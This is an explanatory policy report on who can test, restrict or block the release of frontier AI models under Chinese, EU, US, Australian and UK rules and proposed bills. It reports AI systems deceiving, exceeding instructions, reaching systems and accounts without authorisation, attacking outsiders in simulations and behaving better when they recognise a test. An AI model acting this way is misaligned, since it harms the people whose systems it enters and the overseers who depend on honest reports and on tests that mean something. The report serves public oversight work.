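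China's rules are more specific about tests. A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment and a filing with regulators before it opens to the public. A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee describes how to test the model's answers. Testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers have to be acceptable. The model also has to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

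China requires a pass mark before launch, which is much closer to a set test than anything in the EU or the American states. But the risks listed in its rules are mainly about content, such as political material, discrimination and violations of people's rights, and it has not yet set a pass mark for misaligned behaviour. A model that answered all the questions acceptably but sabotaged its developer's code could pass. The rules also apply to services for the public, so they don't address what a model might do while the company is still using it internally.

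### What if a company promises only light testing?

Suppose a large developer writes in its framework that before each release it will ask the model 20 times for the same impossible piece of software and count how often the model falsely claims success. The company does this, sees no lies, reports the test accurately, and releases the model in Europe and the United States. Twenty runs without a lie are weak evidence even about this one kind of lie, and almost no evidence about other kinds of deception.

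The company has probably not broken SB 53, because it published a framework, followed it and described the result honestly. The small number of runs is not a violation in itself. California might have a case if the framework left out one of the ten required subjects, or if the company claimed that the test had ruled out a loss of control.

New York's law would probably lead to the same result from January. The company would have to describe the test in more detail, which would help critics see how weak it is, but it would still be complying with the law. From 2028, an Illinois auditor would check whether the company had done the 20 runs, and could report substantial compliance if it had.

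The company would face much more serious legal problems in the EU. Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation, and running one scenario 20 times falls well short of what developers and outside evaluators already do. If the company had signed the Code, it would also have broken the Code's requirements on elicitation and loss of control. If it had not signed, it would have to convince the Commission that its test was an adequate alternative.

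The Commission would still have to prove its case. No legal text specifies whether 20 runs are too few or 1,000 are enough, and the company could point out that there is no common standard for deception tests. To fine the company, the Commission would have to find that it had acted intentionally or negligently. Its case would be stronger if the company had seen better tests in its rivals' system cards and ignored them. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

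If the company had instead promised 1,000 runs but done only 20 because it was in a hurry, it would have broken its own framework, and California could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The tests and the risk to the public would be the same as before, but the company had promised more testing. Under the state laws, a cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to promise less.

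## Who can stop the release of a model that fails its tests?

Fines are imposed after a violation, so preventing a release requires a different kind of power. A large enough fine may deter a company from releasing a dangerous model, but a developer that earned $100 million a week from one would make back California's maximum penalty for a single violation in under two hours.

Suppose a company has tested a new model thoroughly and found that it takes unauthorised actions in 30% of long tasks. The model logs into accounts that nobody gave it access to and sometimes hides what it has done. The company is still preparing to sell it in the United States and Europe.

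| Who might step in | What they can do | Legal basis | Trigger | Used so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives and board | Cancel or delay the release | Control of their own company | Their own judgement or the company's framework | Yes, for example with GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Outside evaluator | Warn the company and perhaps the public | Contract or informal agreement | Worrying results | Warnings only |
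| US state | Ask a court to order the company to stop | Consumer-protection law | Deceptive or unfair business conduct | Florida has asked |
| US federal government | Require a licence before foreigners get access | Export-control law | Officials' view of national security | Yes, in June 2026 |
| European Commission | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Article 93 of the AI Act | The Commission considers it necessary and appropriate | Apparently not |

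### The company itself

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model was mainly supposed to improve on GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, where a habit of exceeding instructions can do the most damage.

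This is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a launch because of misaligned behaviour. But waiting was relatively easy for OpenAI because it had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November, so customers got the next Astra model at most about seven weeks later than planned. A company with nothing else to sell would find the decision much harder.

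OpenAI has also paused training twice. Condon (2026) writes in the Associated Press story *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company halted development of its models in July and again in September. OpenAI describes the July pause more narrowly, saying it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It then carried on with smaller training runs, but in mid-August its largest planned run and a significant number of other research jobs were still on hold.

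The second pause began on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal websites. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and nobody outside OpenAI has to agree that the safeguards are good enough.

Some of OpenAI's newer rules are firmer because they set the trigger in advance. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI has also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use, which might stop the model in the example before any employee used it.

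However, companies can reach opposite decisions under their own rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's framework required the company in August to slow development of GPT-6 Astra until it had the right safeguards. The same month, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that this difference could put the two companies on different release schedules as both were preparing to go public. That would put the more cautious company at a disadvantage.

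A board can overrule executives who want to release a model. At OpenAI, the directors of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation may also be able to do this, since a complaint by the Florida Attorney General describes the foundation as the parent that governs the whole organisation. But management seems to have made the decisions to stop releases in 2026, so it is hard to say how a board would act if management disagreed.

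### An outside evaluator

An evaluator that discovered the 30% figure could tell the company's leaders and, if its contract allowed it, the public, but it could not stop the release. Even UK AISI, a government body, lacks that power. It reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders in simulated exercises. OpenAI included an AISI section in the system card and released the model the same day.

According to Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, the card describes a worrying model that researchers can't confidently control. OpenAI limited the first release to businesses so that they could fix weaknesses in their own systems, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). But that restriction was a response to the model's hacking ability, and would do little about a model that misbehaves while working for a legitimate business.

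An evaluator's warning may still matter if the company's customers, its board or a regulator acts on it. That is a good reason to let evaluators publish before release day instead of on it.

### US states and the Florida case

None of the three state AI laws lets an official approve or refuse a release. If the company in the example had promised in its framework to hold back such a model, California could seek a penalty after the release.

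Florida is instead using a consumer-protection law. In June 2026 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, which allows him to ask a court to stop unlawful business conduct. He accuses the company of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and releasing it without proper safeguards. The case went to federal court, but a judge there returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

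On 28 September Uthmeier asked the circuit court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), he wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. He also asked the court to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and to stop the company from misrepresenting how safe and accurate it is. The court appears not to have ruled yet, so OpenAI remains free to develop and release models.

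As evidence, the motion lists the Hugging Face attack and other incidents involving OpenAI's agents. It also uses statements by the company's leaders to argue that OpenAI has asked the government "to tie them to the mast". But Altman had called for a slowdown across the industry, whereas an injunction would bind only OpenAI. The company's spokesman similarly told Walker and Lotz (2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*) that OpenAI supports policies for the entire industry, "not just one company".

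The request to stop new models is probably the hardest part of the motion to win. A judge can fairly easily decide whether an advertisement is misleading and order a company to withdraw it. To supervise how a company trains its next model, the court would have to decide what counts as an adequate guardrail, and specialists disagree about that.

Consumer-protection law is also poorly suited to stopping the model in the example, because the company could make itself harder to stop by disclosing the danger. A state would have a strong case for deception if the company hid the test results and called the model safe. But if the company published the 30% figure prominently, the state would have to argue that selling the model was unfair even to customers who had read the warning.

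### The June 2026 export controls

The federal government has no general power to approve or refuse new AI models. The June executive order did not create one, and Just Security, a legal journal, argues that courts would quickly block a permit system not based on a statute. But ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department used an older power to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.

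Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. On 12 June the department's Bureau of Industry and Security ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, citing national security. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

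The Bureau's power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it require licences for exports of sensitive technology. Under the export rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country (a "deemed export").

The order did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic shut off access for everyone to be sure of complying. The company presumably couldn't tell quickly which of its users were American. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concludes that AI companies must now consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

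On 26 June the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter, which explicitly covers deemed exports. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July.

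The government acted three days after Fable 5's release, far faster than a court or a new law could have. The order applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, so it also restricted internal use, which most rules about releases do not cover.

But a user's nationality is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, because a model that breaks into other people's systems does just as much harm when an American gives it the task. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality reliably, it could have kept selling both models to Americans without changing them.

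The public also can't tell what would have satisfied the government. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* says it was unclear which changes or assurances led officials to lift the controls. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the action "an arbitrary, post-hoc system", but notes that Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases. A commentator in that article suspects that officials were less worried about the model than annoyed with Anthropic, which had tried to limit military uses of Claude. Published criteria would have made that suspicion easier to test.

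### GPT-5.6 and licensing in practice

The government soon intervened with a second company. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a few organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as objecting that such a process should not become "the long-term default". OpenAI agreed anyway, saying this was the best way to work towards wider access.

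This was a request, so it needed no legal basis, and OpenAI could in theory have refused. But two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had made OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, withdraw two models. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) concludes from the GPT-5.6 restriction that the government was starting a policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic.

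Organisations with different politics agree that the testing programme amounts to licensing in practice, although the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the supposedly voluntary programme as involuntary preapproval, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called it voluntary "in name only".

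The description is fair about the pressure on companies, but an ordinary licensing system would also specify what an applicant has to prove, how long the decision will take and how to appeal. Federal officials might never allow the release of the model in the example if they thought it could hack important systems, but they might do nothing if they saw it mainly as an unreliable product.

The administration's attitude can also change. In late September, three months after the government took Fable 5 off the market and around the time of OpenAI's second pause, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reports.

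### The European Commission

The EU has the clearest written power to take a model off the market. Article 93 of the AI Act allows the Commission to ask a developer to meet its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act calls this a "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply. There is no public sign that the Commission has restricted a model since enforcement began in August.

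If a model runs on the company's own computers, withdrawing it would mean switching off access in Europe. Recalling published weights would have little practical effect, because the Commission can't retrieve every copy.

The Commission would have a good case against the model in the example. Frequent unauthorised actions are evidence of a possible loss of control, one of the risks that the Code of Practice requires signatories to assess. If the company's documents did not settle the matter, the Commission could demand access to the model and run its own evaluation. It could also begin a "structured dialogue" with the company. The company might offer new safeguards, and the Commission could then make that offer legally binding. This would give the company a chance to fix the problem without losing the European market.

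But the Act does not require the company to wait for approval. The Code lets a company send its report as late as the day of release, so the AI Office might not learn of the 30% figure until European customers are already using the model, unless a whistleblower reports it earlier.

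## What binding rules have been proposed, and what is said against them?

Neither the United States nor the EU requires a company to get approval before releasing a model, even one that takes unauthorised actions in 30% of long tasks. During 2026, legislators, governments and AI companies proposed binding rules that would give outsiders more information, more time or the power to block a release.

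Some of the pressure came from inside the industry. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It did not ask for a slowdown itself. By December their employers sounded more urgent. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quotes an Axios column that describes the most powerful companies as "begging to be slowed down or stopped".

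The table groups the main proposals by what they would compel.

| What it would compel | Proposal | Trigger | Duty | Enforcer | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework | Developing frontier models | Publish a safety framework, system cards and six-monthly risk reports; report serious security incidents within 15 days | A federal agency | Proposal from June |
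| Access for government testers | Senator Mark Warner's AI Safety Board bill | A planned release | Give access to the model 45 days beforehand | The federal government | Blocked in the Senate on 29 September |
| Independent audit | Australia's planned standards law | Operating in Australia | Allow independent evaluation, maintain security controls, report incidents | A new regulator | Announced on 10 November; no date for a bill |
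| Permission before release | Anthropic's draft federal bill | An imminent risk of catastrophe | Hold the model back if the government blocks it | The federal government | Leaked in October; Anthropic has promised to revise it |
| Limits on training | Dario Amodei's plan | A much stronger new model | Wait before using it to build the next one | The federal government | Outline from 30 November |

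None of these proposals would require a company to get a licence for every release. The closest one would let officials block a release, but the company could go ahead if officials didn't act in time.

Disclosure is the least intrusive duty, and state laws already require a good deal of it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would also require regular risk reports and at least one qualified independent evaluator. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would go further. It would require companies to disclose material changes within four business days and publish figures that auditors can check, including on how far people still oversee automated AI research. It would also have the federal government set binding safety standards.

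### Senator Warner's 45 days

In July, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the Secure AI Development Act. According to *Inside Sen. Mark Warner’s AI plan* (Curi, 2026), the bill would require government testing of the most advanced models before deployment but leave incident reporting voluntary. The state laws instead require companies to report serious incidents and let them choose their own tests.

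Under Warner's AI Safety Board bill, a developer would have to give access to a new model 45 days before releasing it. That is about 32 working days, three times what METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1, so testers could repeat runs that last for days and investigate unexpected results. It is still too short for an eight-week laboratory trial like the one with 153 novices.

A 45-day rule would sometimes give officials a model by the time internal use begins. If it had covered Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview on 7 April, officials would have had the model from 21 February, three days before employees began using it widely. But the 45 days are counted back from release, so the rule would not cover a model that the company never intends to release, such as the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

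The 45-day wait would also be long compared with the time between some releases. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, and 45 days is 60% of that. A company could keep improving the model while officials test it, but the officials would then be testing a version that customers never get. Any such rule has to define which changes require a new wait.

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked the bill on 29 September by objecting to passing it without a vote, which requires every senator's agreement. Supporters can still try the ordinary process of committee review and a vote.

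Cruz does not oppose every federal law on AI safety. Earlier that month, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that Cruz was preparing a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader, John Thune. Gold's sources thought it was the only such bill with a chance of passing before 2027.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Steven Cohen of Columbia University, who expects Democrats to try to regulate AI and the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so a federal law would probably need many Republican votes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is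 more hopeful, and thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing.

### Amodei's plan

In September, Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. His second essay, on 30 November, is an early outline of a law with five parts:

1. A company assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
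2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test the model for risks involving biology, hacking, loss of control and other threats to national security. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Outside evaluators work within the company, with roughly an employee's access.
4. A much stronger model has to wait before it can help to improve later ones.
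5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The plan would cover a company's internal use of its models, which Warner's 45-day period would not. OpenAI would have had to assess the risks of its research model before using it, if the model counted as frontier.

According to Stanton, Amodei wants decisions to block a model to follow a defined administrative process "to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The June export-control order against his company fits the description of such a judgement call fairly well.

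The waiting period, the most unusual part, is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own capabilities without human involvement. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) gives the proposed length as 60 to 90 days. If a company produced a much stronger model every 120 days, the wait would reduce the time each model could spend helping to build its successor from 120 days to between 30 and 60. Evaluators would have the first 60 to 90 days to look for problems that the model might otherwise pass on.

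A company could weaken this rule by improving its models in small steps, none of them big enough to trigger the wait. It could also break the rule unnoticed, since outsiders can't see which model wrote a piece of research code. The waiting period therefore depends on the embedded evaluators, who could check the logs.

The fifth part would use capability thresholds to block models whose safety and security had not kept pace with their capabilities. It is the hardest part to write into law. In October, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the ideas about pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy language.

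Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the plan voluntarily. Amodei writes that it has started working with embedded evaluators, as it promised in September. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making later models more capable, though safety and security work can go ahead. It has also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, and paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments and not permanent commitments. The 14 days are between a sixth and a quarter of what he wants the law to require, so Anthropic is not yet testing whether a company can manage the full wait.

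### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

Six weeks before that essay, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine each company periodically and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.

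Critics object mainly to the word "only". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market. The model that logs into other people's accounts in 30% of long tasks is an example. Evaluators could easily show that it misbehaves, but they would probably struggle to show that it was about to cause a billion dollars of damage, and the damage might have begun by the time they could.

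Hashim also considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Mowshowitz thinks a company that circulates a bill tells Congress what it is asking for, so a weak draft can become the starting point for negotiation.

Cimino replied in a statement that the draft translated Anthropic's June framework into legal language for a few offices, and left out some things the company would like to see in law (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). Anthropic promised changes within days (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). On 7 December, Amodei said he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, 2026).

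His November plan is stronger, since it would let the government act against any "unacceptable risk to the public" and against internal training as well as releases. But it is an essay, while a legislator could introduce the October draft as written.

### Should federal law override state laws?

The draft would also have preempted, or overridden, some state AI laws. Cruz has wanted to go much further. In 2025 he promised to revive a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI laws after fellow Republicans removed it from a budget bill, according to Biometric Update's *Senator Cruz faces obstacles in bid to preempt state AI standards*.

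Supporters of preemption usually argue that companies should not have to follow 50 sets of rules. For frontier models, complying with different state laws is not yet a heavy burden, because the laws in California, New York and Illinois are so similar. The biggest difference is that Illinois requires an annual audit, and a weak federal law could abolish that requirement before the first audit in 2028.

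Congress can override state laws on the day a bill takes effect, but it can't create competent auditors that quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes this criticism of a framework that OpenAI published in June, shortly before Anthropic's. It finds that OpenAI set out preemption in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that the rest of the scheme depends on. States could lose their laws years before the federal replacement worked.

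Anthropic's published position is that Congress should override state law only with a federal regime at least as strict, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Amodei now wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. ARI would leave states with full authority until Congress has passed and implemented a strong law. ARI's position is the safest of the three, since even a strong law wouldn't protect anyone without staff or test methods.

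Congress has so far done little to justify overriding state laws. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected topics, listed one enacted law as of 3 August, on sexual images published without consent.

### Australia plans a law

Australia's plan began after an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access in June to a statistics service linked to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The government ordered a rapid review in September and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). One recommendation was to consider criminal penalties for the worst violations.

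On the same day, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a law with a regulator to enforce it. Frontier developers would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and quickly notify the government of incidents. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, reports that developers would also have to carry out risk assessments and make continuing disclosures about their safety frameworks.

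A duty to allow an evaluation is weaker than a duty to pass one, so the rule's effect depends largely on what the regulator can do when a model does badly. The Australian government also has to make its definition of a frontier company, a developer of the most technologically advanced models, precise enough for a court to apply. It has not set a date for introducing the bill, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026).

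### Britain declines, for fear of losing access

The British government had seemed to be moving the same way. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) reports that in September a spokesperson warned against assuming that current rules, which are general laws on matters such as data protection and product safety, would "always be sufficient" as AI improves. By October, ministers were struggling to agree on how far new rules should go and which risks they should address, according to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026).

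*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps. They include no legal power to get access to models, no independent checks on safety claims, no controls on internal use, and no power to stop a dangerous model. UK AISI currently needs companies' permission to access their models.

On 6 December, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a law requiring independent tests. He told the BBC that the United States and China dominate frontier development and that Britain could lose access to foreign models if it acted alone (Business Quarter, 2026, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*). He said such a law was "not something any one country could pass", after a week in which MI6 and the prime minister had both warned about AI (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not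 something any one country could pass’*).

The worry has some basis, because the US government had asked American developers not to share new models with UK AISI before release, though it later reversed the request. If British law had required early access, an American developer would have had to refuse its own government or keep the model out of Britain. If it kept the model out, British hospitals and businesses would have lost a useful product, while an attacker abroad could still have used it against them.

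But companies selling in the EU already have to evaluate their most advanced models by state-of-the-art methods. If Britain accepted the same evidence, a British testing requirement would add little to their costs and give them little reason to leave a large market. Australia is a smaller market, and its government evidently thinks it can take the risk of companies leaving. Reynolds's argument is stronger against rules that only Britain would have, such as a long wait for AISI's approval.

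### The Paris Call and the United Nations

If many countries adopted the same rules, a company could not avoid them by skipping one market. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November is a small step in that direction. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents.

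The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. The alerts could still be valuable. Hugging Face spent days reconstructing an attack without knowing whose model was behind it, and a working alert system might have shortened the investigation.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A year is very little time to agree on a treaty with inspections, but governments might manage to agree on a definition of a serious incident and a minimum set of tests, which national laws could then adopt.

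### Are the companies writing rules for their own benefit?

Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes an industry gaining control over the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks had similarly suggested in September that the researcher Jacob Coxon's alarming resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Doescher (2026, *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*) argues that Anthropic needs to hold its place in what is effectively an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating.

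People who want strict rules share this suspicion. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to oppose regulation but would not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* that Sacks also asks why companies need the government's permission to slow down. They don't need it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have delayed models. Amodei answers that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public, however careful the others are. This is the collective-action problem again, and it remains even if companies are free to slow down on their own.

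A company can profit from a rule that is also good for everyone else, so its motives don't settle whether the rule is good. The leaked draft suggests that capture is a real danger, though in a different form from the one Sacks describes. A law that an AI company helps write may be too easy on that company, for instance by setting a very high bar for blocking its models. Legislators can reduce this danger by keeping companies from choosing their own evaluators or deciding what counts as unacceptable. Anthropic's June framework sensibly proposes a system to rate evaluators and assign them to companies.

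### Would China catch up?

Amodei thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If a 90-day wait delayed American progress by 90 days, it would use up a quarter to half of that lead, and the wait would apply again to each much stronger model.

The true delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models. Amodei would also try to slow China down. According to Stanton, his measures are strict export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, a ban on remote access to data centres, better protection of model weights, and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Security is particularly important because the lead disappears if somebody steals the weights, however fast the company was working.

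The objection about China is stronger against some rules than others. A 45-day test before release delays sales, but the company can keep using the model for its own research during the test, so it loses money but gives Chinese developers little advantage. Limits on training slow the research itself. A government worried about China could therefore adopt the testing rules now and make the waiting period depend on an agreement with Beijing. The two governments have taken a first step towards an agreement by planning a hotline to report AI incidents.

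### Small companies and open models

Testing has fixed costs, which take a larger share of a small company's revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. That is at most 0.12% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, the level at which most duties under the American state laws begin. For a start-up earning $5 million, it would be 6% to 12%.

Exempting small companies solves this problem, but a start-up's model can be as dangerous as a large company's, and if the start-up publishes the weights, nobody can take them back. The Commons committee wants stronger safeguards for such irreversible releases. Developers of open models can fairly object that they have less income to pay for tests because they give their work away, and that researchers and small businesses depend on these models.

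A rule based on what a model can do would be fairer than one based on revenue. Every developer above a certain amount of training compute could run a cheap set of automated tests, and only those with worrying results would need the expensive ones. A public body could pay for the expensive tests when the developer is small. Parekh notes that Amodei's plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which spares most small developers. The plan would also miss an open model some months behind the frontier, even if that model could help with a serious attack.

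### Are the tests good enough to stop a release?

A government that can block a model's release needs a way to decide when to do so. If the tests are poor, officials may block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one, and their approval could give the public false confidence.

If a law required evidence that a model attacks outsiders in fewer than 0.1% of long tasks, testers would need about 3,000 runs without an attack, by the 3/*n* rule. If each run took 34 hours, like the longest in Anthropic's incidents, about 100 copies of the model running in parallel could finish in 45 days, and a large developer could easily supply the computing power. It would be harder to choose 3,000 tasks that resemble real use and to make sure the model doesn't behave better because it recognises a test. Without both, a fixed pass mark could give officials a precise attack rate for conditions that differ from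 real use.

The immaturity of the tests is a good reason not to write a pass mark into law yet, but a weaker reason to leave the decision with the company, which relies on the same tests and earns money if it releases the model. Requirements for access, disclosure and full test logs could take effect before the tests are mature, and would help to improve them.

Blocking a release is also easier to justify when tests have found dangerous behaviour. A clean result is weak evidence of safety, but a model that repeatedly breaks into outsiders' systems has shown that it can and will do so. Officials could start with a temporary hold, explain it to the company, and lift it after a fixed period unless they could identify a specific remaining danger. If they were wrong, the company would lose some weeks of sales.
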